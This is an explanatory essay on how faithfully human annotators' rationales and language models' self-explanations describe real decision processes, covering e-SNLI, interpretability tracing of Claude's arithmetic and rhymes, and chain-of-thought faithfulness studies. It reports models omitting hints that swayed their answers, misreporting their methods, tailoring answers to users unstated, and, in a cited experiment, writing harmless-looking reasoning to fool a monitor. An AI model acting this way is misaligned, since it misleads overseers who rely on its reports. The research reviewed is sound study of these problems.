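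These are good defences of the human practice of giving reasons, and they also explain why people so readily argue for moral positions, even ones they had just rejected, as in the choice-blindness surveys. But they don't justify the reasons given by the model in the example. If a reason is a commitment, the speaker has to keep to it or withdraw it, and the model does neither. When Royzman and colleagues confronted students with a contradiction between their principle and their verdict, two of them revised one or the other. Training a model on separate examples doesn't require it to resolve such contradictions, because the loss doesn't compare what it wrote about one case with its verdict on another.

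A developer could demand consistency by training the model on pairs of cases and penalising contradictions, but would then have to decide whether to change the stated principle or the verdicts. If the model has to apply "killing an innocent person is wrong" consistently, it will judge that Nina was wrong to vent the gas, which most people in the example accept. If it has to keep the human verdicts, it needs a reason that most people don't give. Philosophers have long discussed one such reason, the doctrine of double effect. Since most of the annotators never mentioned it, the case for including it in the training data would rest on philosophers' arguments and on experiments with pairs of stories.

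## Crowdworkers' explanations as training data

The people in the gas-leak example explained their own verdicts. For e-SNLI, a collection of more than half a million written explanations, researchers instead gave workers a label and had them explain it.

### One item, from caption to model

e-SNLI builds on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The first sentences are image captions. To get the second ones, as *NILE* (2020) recounts, researchers showed workers a caption and asked them to write a new sentence for each label. One caption was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick." For "contradiction", a worker came up with "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." In a sense, the pair is a contradiction because somebody ordered one.

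In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave workers a pair of sentences and the label for the relation between them, and asked why that label applied. Workers had to highlight at least one essential word in each sentence, then write an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words along with some others. One worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

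This is a reasonable justification, and writing it took no introspection. The worker was given the label and wasn't asked whether they agreed with it. Someone who thought the pair was neutral would still have had to explain why it was a contradiction. Because these explanations don't report the worker's own judgement, Nisbett and Wilson's findings don't count against them. For the same reason, a model can't learn from them what an accurate report of a judgement looks like.

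Workers also had an incentive to be brief. Some put the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", and the researchers collected new explanations to replace the 11% that resembled a template. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, they judged about 10% to be wrong. Among the explanations for entailment, about 20% were wrong.

Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to choose a label and write an explanation. In training, each explanation began with the dataset's label, even if the network had chosen another. Like imitation training generally, this taught the network what workers write about a pair of sentences with a given label. In testing, the explanation began with the network's own label. The network labelled 84% of pairs correctly, the same as a network that gave no explanations. It got 80 of the first 100 test pairs right,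 and the researchers judged 35% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct. They judged whether the explanations were true of the sentences, not whether they were true of the network.

In one pair of sentences, the first describes three men in hoods standing in a street facing the camera, and the second says they are posing for a picture. The network labelled the pair "neutral" instead of "entailment", and generated the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues infer that it missed the words "facing the camera". That may be right, but the network had learned to generate explanations that suit the label, so it might have produced the same one if it had chosen "neutral" for some other reason.

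Another experiment reversed the order, with one network writing an explanation and a second choosing a label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, but up to 64% of the explanations were correct. Here the explanation does affect the label, because the second network has no other input. But a network could recover the label from a worker's explanation alone 97% of the time. The first network could therefore choose "neutral" because of an irrelevant word and write a sentence beginning "Just because", and the second could infer the label from the style of that sentence.

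### Different questions, different explanations

Tan argues that datasets of "explanations" contain at least three kinds of thing: mechanisms, evidence and procedures. A mechanism is an account of how the label follows from the text. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the mechanism could be that "it" in the second sentence of an article refers to the album, and that the date after "released" is in 1997. The evidence would be the relevant sentences of the article. An example of a procedure is deciding that two people are married if the words "and his wife" appear between their names.

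Explanations that only highlight evidence leave out how the words lead to the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that if someone highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether a model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. Explanations that give a procedure include this step, so a programmer can turn them into rules. The explanation then accurately describes how the program decides, regardless of how the person who wrote it would have decided.

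"Why does this text have this label?" is too open a question to put to workers, so researchers substitute narrower ones. Tan's collection of instructions includes these:

| Material | What annotators had to provide |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (2007) | The most important words that would tell someone to see the film, or not to |
| Film reviews (2020) | All words that reflect the sentiment |
| Claims to fact-check | Sentences that would by themselves give strong reason to believe or reject the claim |
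| Driving videos | What the driver is doing and why, from a driving instructor's point of view |
| Pronoun puzzles | How they would decide whom the pronoun refers to |
| Web pages | Text that supports their decision about whether the page is relevant |

Only the last two ask annotators how they themselves decide. The people watching the driving videos explain a stranger's behaviour from the outside, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did.

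Even the two instructions for film reviews lead to different data. If a review contains ten positive words, an annotator following the 2007 instruction might mark the four strongest, while one following the 2020 instruction would mark all ten. A model trained on the first annotator's marks could reproduce them perfectly and still find only 40% of the "correct" words when graded against the second's.

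Tan also separates emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In emulation tasks, such as judging whether a review sounds positive, people supply the labels and models learn to match them. In discovery tasks, such as predicting how many people will share a tweet or whether a treatment works, the labels come from events in the world, and a model may find patterns that no person has noticed. A human explanation of why a tweet spread may not be a sound justification. Most explanation datasets cover emulation tasks, though Tan counts the Frogger players' spoken rationales as an exception because players often choose poor moves.

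People can explain wrong labels, and they still give explanations in tasks they do badly. Tan sees this as a reason to doubt that explanations contain the reasoning that leads to a correct label. The form used to collect e-SNLI is open to this problem, because crowdworkers would have explained a mistaken label just as they explained a correct one.

Crowdworkers also write bad explanations for correct labels. One of Tan's examples from e-SNLI has the caption "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the second sentence "Men are attending a festival." The explanation, "The men are attending the festival", just repeats the second sentence. In another example, spectators are watching bikers on a stone road, and the second sentence says that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, which may be true, but a competition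 doesn't imply a stone road.

In both cases the second sentence nearly repeats the first, so there was little to explain. Tan notes that everyday explanations always leave steps out, which seems a fair excuse in the festival example but not in the bikers example.

### What rationales teach, 2019 to 2025

Explanations like these could still help a model learn its task. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, mostly on models that are tiny by current standards.

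Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two networks to classify film reviews. One learned which sentences people had highlighted, and the other learned how much weight to give each sentence without the highlights. The first classified 90% of 200 test reviews correctly and the second 88.5%, a difference of three reviews. For reviews that both networks got right, crowdworkers compared the three sentences each network had weighted most heavily. They judged that the first network's sentences supported the classification better in 43% of cases, and the second's in 20%.

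The losing network, trained without rationales, often picked plot summary, such as a line about the limits of New York society, where the rationale-trained network picked "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". The plot sentences are less convincing, but if the network was giving them weight, a developer would want to know. On the few reviews that both networks got wrong, the rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported its mistake, while the other highlighted more sentences that pointed to the right answer. Strout and colleagues call this too small-scale to be conclusive, but if the pattern holds up, training on rationales made the network's errors harder to spot.

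In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied when highlights could improve a model's accuracy. When they gave a trained model only the sentences that people had highlighted in a reading-comprehension dataset, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Of the 26% of questions it got wrong, it would have got 27% right with the full text. The highlights therefore corrected about 13% of all its answers and spoiled about 7%. When they trained models to find such highlights themselves, accuracy improved by 3% on this dataset and by 0.4% on e-SNLI.

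Free-text explanations can also be uninformative. CoS-E is a dataset of workers' explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks why a person would like to have a large house, and the explanation for the answer "lots of space" is "This word is most relevant". *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports that 93% of CoS-E's explanations add no background knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. The paper's estimates vary by method. Sorting 1,221 explanations by hand gave 88%, and a survey of raters gave 70%. In the survey, the figure was only 14% for ECQA, a later dataset with stricter instructions for the same kind of question.

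Sun and colleagues also found that training with just 5% of CoS-E's explanations could raise a model's accuracy from 41% to 60%, a relative gain of 47%, on the 59 test questions whose explanations added knowledge without revealing the answer. The model also had the human explanations during the test. When it had only the question, training with explanations lowered its accuracy from 57% to 54%. So the model had learned to use a person's explanation when it had one, rather than to reason better.

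Researchers also hoped that explanations would stop models from relying on spurious correlations, meaning cues that go with a label in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right. SNLI contains many such cues. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) list "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. These associations probably arose because workers who had to contradict a caption often reused the same tricks, such as writing that the people in it were asleep.

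Ross and colleagues trained six models with and without explanations, then tested them on pairs containing cues that point to the wrong label. With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised one model's accuracy on these pairs from 48% to 51%. With 10,000 examples, they lowered another model's from 71% to 67%. In general, explanations helped some models when data were scarce and tended to hurt when there was more, although within a model family, larger models benefited more.

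The evidence was not much clearer by 2025. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested highlights with four small language models on six datasets, including e-SNLI. Highlights sometimes helped a model handle new topics, but this depended on the task and the model. Highlights did not help more when they contained enough information to predict the label by themselves.

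Quality ratings are also a poor guide to explanations' usefulness for training. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that wrote explanations for ECQA questions. Raters found valid reasoning in 29% of one model's explanations and 11% of the other's, but classifiers trained on the two sets were 46% and 47% accurate. The same raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of the human explanations.

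### How closely models now match human reasons

Recent studies have compared people's reasons with those of much stronger models. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. For some cases, judges also chose reasons from a fixed list. In the first two rows below, they could tick several principles, and the score is the number of principles both judges ticked divided by the number at least one of them ticked. The last row gives the share of cases in which two judges chose the same reason.

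| Reasons for | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an act wrong | .42 | .69 | .35 |
| Moral verdicts on an excuse | .27 | .48 | .24 |
| Calling an expectation fair or unfair | .73 | .76 | .65 |

The last column also includes smaller models. People's reasons differ from one another's nearly as much as the models' reasons differ from people's. The leading models resemble each other far more than people do, which a comparison with the majority verdict would not reveal. Machidon and colleagues note that the chosen reasons are not evidence of what caused a model's verdict.

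In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons that 19 models gave for preferring one AI answer to another with experts' reasons for the same preference. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. In one case, experts preferred a set of advertisements partly because it kept to a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 also gave this reason, while the smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but praised its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading.

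Wang and colleagues describe o3-mini as right for the wrong reasons, and treat giving the same reasons as people as a sign that a model judges as they do. But their score only compares the text of one explanation with another. The emoji may well have influenced o3-mini's choice. If so, its explanation was a poor justification but an accurate report of its process. o3's explanation shows that it could tell which advertisements were too long, but not that length decided its choice.

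A model trained with a reward that depended on both the right preference and the experts' reasons performed an average of 5% better on two benchmarks than one trained on preferences alone. This is good evidence that experts' reasons help a model learn the task, at least when the reasons are specific enough to check.

### A model that highlights the right words

Suppose a model labels a sentence pair "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "sleeping", regardless of the first sentence. Its developer also trains it to highlight the words that e-SNLI's workers highlight. Given "A man is surfing a big wave" and "A man is sleeping in bed", the model outputs "contradiction" and highlights "surfing" and "sleeping". The label is correct and a worker would highlight the same words, but "surfing" had no influence on the label.

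A second model that does compare the sentences and gives the same label and highlights would get the same agreement score, even though the highlights are accurate only for the second model.

A truthful version of the first model would highlight only "sleeping", one of the worker's two words, so its F1 score would be 0.67 instead of 1. A developer who chose between the versions by their agreement with people would therefore pick the misleading one. The e-SNLI form would also have rejected the truthful answer, because it required a highlighted word in each sentence of a contradiction.

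The developer could expose the cue by changing the caption to "A man has dozed off in bed". The label should now be "entailment", but the model still predicts "contradiction".

Camburu and colleagues found that a network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 explanations. They concluded that producing correct explanations from spurious cues is much harder than producing correct labels. That is true of a network that can't see the caption, but one that sees both sentences can take its label from the cue and its explanation from the caption, as in the surfing example. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive explanations can hide spurious correlations in this way.

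Some designs make the predicted label depend on the highlights. In the models that Carton and colleagues trained to find highlights, one network selects words and a second chooses the label from little or nothing else. The second network can still ignore a selected word such as "surfing", and the position of the highlights can reveal the label. For neutral pairs, workers were allowed to highlight words only in the second sentence, so a network can recognise many of these pairs from the position of the highlights alone.

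Experiments also show that explanations that agree more with people's are not always more faithful to the model. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four language models which words had mattered when they classified film reviews. On the English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately with people. A technique that traces a model's output back through its layers picked words that hardly matched people's choices. Brandl and Eberle then used a common test of faithfulness, hiding the chosen words to see how far the model's confidence fell. The models' own choices and the tracing technique did about equally well.

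The words that people highlighted in the review mattered just as much as the words the models chose, although those people knew nothing about the models. The models' choices therefore fail the observer test here, since a stranger could choose equally well just by reading the review.

Ratings of how convincing an explanation sounds are no more sensitive. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training models to base their explanations and answers on the same parts of the input. Annotators rated the explanations 2.92 out of 3 before the training and 2.88 after. The paper used the ratings only to check that the explanations still read well, and says that annotators can't assess whether an explanation and answer rely on the same parts of the input.

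### When a justification is enough

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also ask what an explanation helps people do. It suggests treating a language model's explanation as an argument for a person to weigh, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. For example, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

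This works when the doctor can check the argument. If the model's explanation is that an X-ray shows fluid in the lung, the doctor can look at the X-ray. It works less well for people who can't check. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find models' explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating explanations as arguments, but they also say that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". These positions can be reconciled if the need for faithfulness depends on the action. A doctor treating a patient acts on the claim about the lung, which can be true whatever the model did. A developer fixing the model, or a patient contesting its decision, acts on a claim about the model. The uses Herrewijnen and colleagues have in mind include debugging and accountability, which require more than a good argument because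 they depend on what the model did.

There is also a dispute over whether this holds machines to a higher standard than people. We accept a doctor's reasons without experimenting on the doctor, even though decades of psychology research suggest that some of those reasons misidentify what caused the doctor's decision. One could argue that it is unfair to require better explanations from a model than from a doctor.

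Wang's work on whether models can explain human decisions draws the opposite conclusion from the same psychology. Wang argues that language models inherit the problem of convincing but ungrounded reasons, so human confabulation does not excuse theirs. There are also practical reasons to hold models to a higher standard than people. A developer can rerun a model with one detail changed, which is rarely possible with a doctor, and if a model relies on a bad cue, every copy of it will too. We also know a good deal about how people tend to go wrong, whereas a model might diagnose from the font on an X-ray's label, which few patients would suspect a doctor of doing.

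Human and machine explanations can both be judged by whether they help others predict what their author will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested language models this way. Other models predicted their behaviour with and without seeing their explanations, and the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. The test needs no human rationales. People would get mixed results on it. A renter who says that size mattered most would usually help us predict their next choice, but people explaining their opinion of a job applicant whose file they had read would often mislead us about whom they would like.

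The charge of a double standard doesn't fit e-SNLI well. The worker who wrote about the stick was explaining how two sentences are related, and nobody asked how the worker had reached a decision. If a model gives the same sentence as the reason for its own answer, the sentence becomes a claim about how the model reached that answer.

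## Language models that describe their work as a human would

Language models can learn what human explanations sound like from their general training text, without a dataset like e-SNLI, because that text includes many descriptions by people of how they did a sum, wrote a song or settled on an answer. When someone asks a model how it did one of these things, it may give the account a person would give, including parts that can't be true of a computer program.

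### A poem read aloud

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote six rhyming lines and a list of six steps. According to the list, it had jotted down phrases such as "gentle giants", pictured elephants on the savanna, chosen a rhyme scheme, and finally read the poem aloud several times, adjusting the wording until it felt right.

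Gemini could not read the poem aloud. It hadn't revised the poem either, because it wrote each word once and this version had no hidden reasoning stage for drafting. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that Gemini was imitating the way people describe their writing. They allow that some of the steps it described may loosely correspond to something in the model. For example, rhyming the first two lines made the next two more likely to rhyme.

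The prompt's wording implied there was a creative process to describe, which encouraged this kind of answer. Comșa and Shanahan present the reply as a representative example without measuring how often Gemini gives such accounts.

A human-sounding account of writing a poem could also be true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model represented "rabbit" internally as a possible rhyme, and it then wrote a line leading to that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. If the model had said, as many poets do, that it chose the rhyme first, it would have been right, though it might only have been repeating them.

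### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to answer in one word. At school, most people learn to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The model used two paths at the same time:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Internal features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated another feature, which represents a sum of about 92.
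- The other path found only the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combined the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method, including the carried 1. That method proves that the answer is 95, so the description justifies the answer, but it misreports how Claude computed it. The last-digit path never produced a 15, so there was no 1 to carry, and the 9 in the tens place came from the estimate.

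The difference would matter to anyone trying to fix the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, but a model whose estimate is too high might output 105. An engineer who believed the model's explanation would then look for a fault in a carrying step that doesn't exist.

Some of the evidence for the two paths comes from a different task. The model used the same "6 plus 9" feature to predict that volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, so the "6 plus 9" feature does help to determine the last digit.

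The method in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, follows the steps of a "replacement model" that approximates parts of the original. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the original model's computation, even for short prompts. The rest could include a carrying step, but the two paths are enough to produce the answer without one.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the addition example as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous. An explanation that only left out the rough estimate would be lossy, but Claude's also added a step.

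Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such guidance. We would expect this from imitation training, because the text the model is trained to imitate doesn't depend on how the model computes its answers.

### Content, habit and reward

Both examples look like human explanations that the model has picked up, but a model could learn false explanations from people in several ways. It could copy what people say about a task, it could copy their habit of always giving a reason, or human raters could reward it for giving reasons that sound plausible.

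The poem is good evidence that models copy content, because it is hard to see where the reading aloud could have come from except human accounts of writing. The carried 1 also suggests this. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models' explanations resemble reasoning because the texts they learn from contain human patterns of explanation, such as what tends to follow the word "because". They base this argument on how models work and do not test where any particular explanation came from.

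To show that a model has copied the habit of giving reasons, researchers would need cases where it gives a reason but has nothing to report. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator. It didn't have one, and researchers found no trace of a calculation. Training can weaken the tendency to make something up, but in this model the training to admit ignorance evidently covered questions about unfamiliar people and not questions about its own arithmetic. When the researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", but when they asked in a chat which sport he plays, it said it had no record of such a person.

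Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model's reward depended partly on whether a monitor approved of its written reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still following harmful strategies. Rewarding how reasoning looks can therefore make it a less accurate account of what the model does. The monitor was looking for misbehaviour, however, so the result may not apply to people rewarding explanations they like.

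*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* indirectly tests whether training rewards models for hiding reasons that people disapprove of. If it does, their explanations should be most misleading about characteristics such as race and sex. The paper counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five of the models predicting the explaining model's behaviour to the wrong answer. In a task about predicting people's income, such failures were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education changed as when it stayed the same. Changing the person's race, sex or age made no difference. This is evidence against hidden bias as the main cause of misleading explanations in that task, but it doesn't rule out that raters reward other kinds of plausible reasons.

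These three routes could explain where a false account comes from, but not why the model didn't give a true one. The simplest explanation is that the model had no access to the process, so it gave an account that its training made likely.

### An experiment with an invented operation

To separate these possibilities, researchers could invent an arithmetic operation that nobody has written about and train four copies of a small model to give the same correct answers. The copies would differ in what else they read:

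| Copy | Accounts of the operation | Other training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People describe method A | Ordinary |
| 2 | People describe method B | Ordinary |
| 3 | None | Ordinary |
| 4 | None | People often say they don't know how they did something |

If copies 1 and 2 calculate in the same way but describe methods A and B, they have copied their descriptions from what they read. Researchers would have to look inside both models to check that the calculations match, because reading about a method might change how a model calculates. If copy 3 gives a confident account while copy 4 says it doesn't know, the difference comes from the habit of giving reasons. Raters could then reward copy 4 for convincing explanations. If it stops admitting ignorance, the reward has produced the same effect as that habit.

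None of this would show whether the models have access to their own calculations. To test that, the researchers could change a calculation from the inside, as they did with the journal, and see whether the explanation changes too. If it doesn't, the model may lack access, or it may have access but never have needed to use it. The researchers could then train the model to describe some of these changes correctly and test it on new ones. Correct descriptions of the new changes would be evidence against a permanent lack of access, and some training on models' own behaviour has already improved their self-reports. But the training might have created access that the model didn't have before.

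### Hidden cues

Researchers have studied unreported influences on a larger scale by hiding cues in questions. They check whether a cue changes a model's answer, and then whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Barez and colleagues describe an early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer they had chosen, much as the stocking shoppers were influenced by position but cited quality.

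Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, trained to reason at length in writing, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. The rates varied widely by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on how the answers were classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers.

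Many models write their reasoning in a separate section before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked both the reasoning and the answer for mentions of the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, and in 0.5%, only in the answer. A simple lack of access can't explain why the model left the hint out of the answer in those 55.4% of cases, because it had just written about the hint in its reasoning.

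Mentioning a hint is different from recognising its influence. The students who said "Tide" could recall the word pair "ocean–moon" but almost never gave it as a reason. A keyword search can't distinguish a model that only mentions the hint from one that gives it as the reason for its answer.

A model may also contain information about the influence before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions, made before the model had written any reasoning, were as good as those of a language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards. This shows that the information was inside the model, but not that the model could put it into words.

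Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model could learn about the user's politics from a summary or from raw material such as emails. This information came from the user's message or from a tool the model had apparently used.

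All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The researchers also measured the share of all cases with a cue in which a model followed the preference without stating the decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two sources on this measure by at most 7 points. However, each question had two sides and only 43% to 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, so some of the matches that the models didn't explain may have been coincidences, although the researchers left out questions on which a model took a firm position without the cue.

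Barez and colleagues (November 2026) conclude that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model without further checks. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model worked, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. Much of their evidence of unfaithfulness comes from older models, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that developers still find some unfaithful reasoning in their newest models, with improvement at Anthropic and signs of decline in some scenarios at OpenAI.

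Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had models answer the same questions many times and checked whether any of the explanations mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and a hint attributed to a professor, one small model mentioned the hint at least once in almost 90% of cases, though two others stayed below 50%. The paper argues that much of what researchers call unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87^16). A user who reads one explanation from that model would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

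### Reasoning that produces the answer

Written reasoning can help produce a model's answer, rather than being made up afterwards, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If Claude had written out the school method before answering 36 + 59, the carried 1 might have helped to produce the 95.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing a step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm has a long side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose a researcher changes 13 to 14 in the model's text and lets it continue. If it now answers 31, it was using the written number. If it still answers 30, it may have reached the answer another way, or corrected the mistake without writing the correction. The test isn't perfect, because a model may behave strangely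 when its reasoning contains something it would never have written.

Anthropic found that Claude's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal activity and sometimes didn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. Another problem required it to multiply 5 by a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented the multiplication as if it had led to the answer.

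How faithful a model's written reasoning is seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning doesn't describe the model's computation. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The filler gave the models more room to compute, and ordinary sentences could help in the same way.

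### Reporting the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan also give an example of a report that does depend on the state it describes. Language models have a setting called the temperature, T, which controls how randomly they choose words. A model gives each possible next word i a score z_i and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(z_i/T). If only two words are possible and their scores differ by 2, the model chooses the higher-scoring word 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5.

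In one test, Gemini Pro 1.0 was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

Gemini could not have copied its report of its sampling temperature from human introspection, because people have no sampling temperature. The temperature affected the style of the sentence Gemini wrote, and Gemini inferred the temperature from that style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature helped to cause an accurate report of it. Their definition fits the view that people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's.

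Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could have made the same inference. They compare the case to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues require an introspective report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with equal or less computation.

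They then asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) accepts the interpretation that the temperature reports are inferences from cues that anyone can use.

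The temperature reports therefore fail the observer test, and in the larger experiment they were also inaccurate. The original example still differs from the poem, because changing the model's internal state changed its report through text that an outsider could also read.

There is better evidence that some explanations contain information outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, even when the other models were stronger.

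Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were still highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### The comparison with human confabulation

Models' false accounts, like people's, are fluent, suit the question, and give no sign that information is missing. Both also tend to follow a shared theory of how people do such things. Anyone who learned addition at school could have written Claude's explanation, much as observers who had never seen the job applicant's file could predict what its readers would say had influenced them.

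The cosine example resembles the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel, since Claude and the patient each fitted a story to an outcome that was already settled. But the patient's speaking hemisphere had never received the snow scene, whereas Claude's prompt contained the user's suggested answer.

It's also unclear whether a model can be sincere, as the definition of confabulation requires. Someone who thinks "the professor says C, so I'll go with C" and then gives a different reason is withholding something, not confabulating. Many of the model answers that omit a hint may be closer to withholding. Language-model judges that defended choices they hadn't made may have been deferring to the user rather than lacking insight into their own choices. We can establish that an explanation is false without knowing what the model believed, or whether it believed anything.

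The comparison is also misleading about where the errors come from. When a person confabulates, the account is wrong about the person who gives it. Because of the process gap, a model's account can be false even if it was true of the people it came from:

| Account | True of the people who give it? | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| "I carried the 1" | Usually | No, for Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-word answer |
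| "I read the poem aloud" | Often | No, for Gemini |
| "I chose the rhyme first" | Often | Yes, for Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet |
| "It's the sheerest" | No, for the stocking shoppers | No, for a model that learned to choose by position |

Only the last row shows an error that a model picked up from people, and it comes from the imaginary training set based on the stocking survey. The hidden-cue studies don't clearly provide a real example. People who write worked solutions to exam questions don't mention the letter of the correct option, because they didn't use it to find the answer. A model trained on their honest solutions can learn to write only about the subject matter, and so leave out the letter even when it influenced the model's choice.

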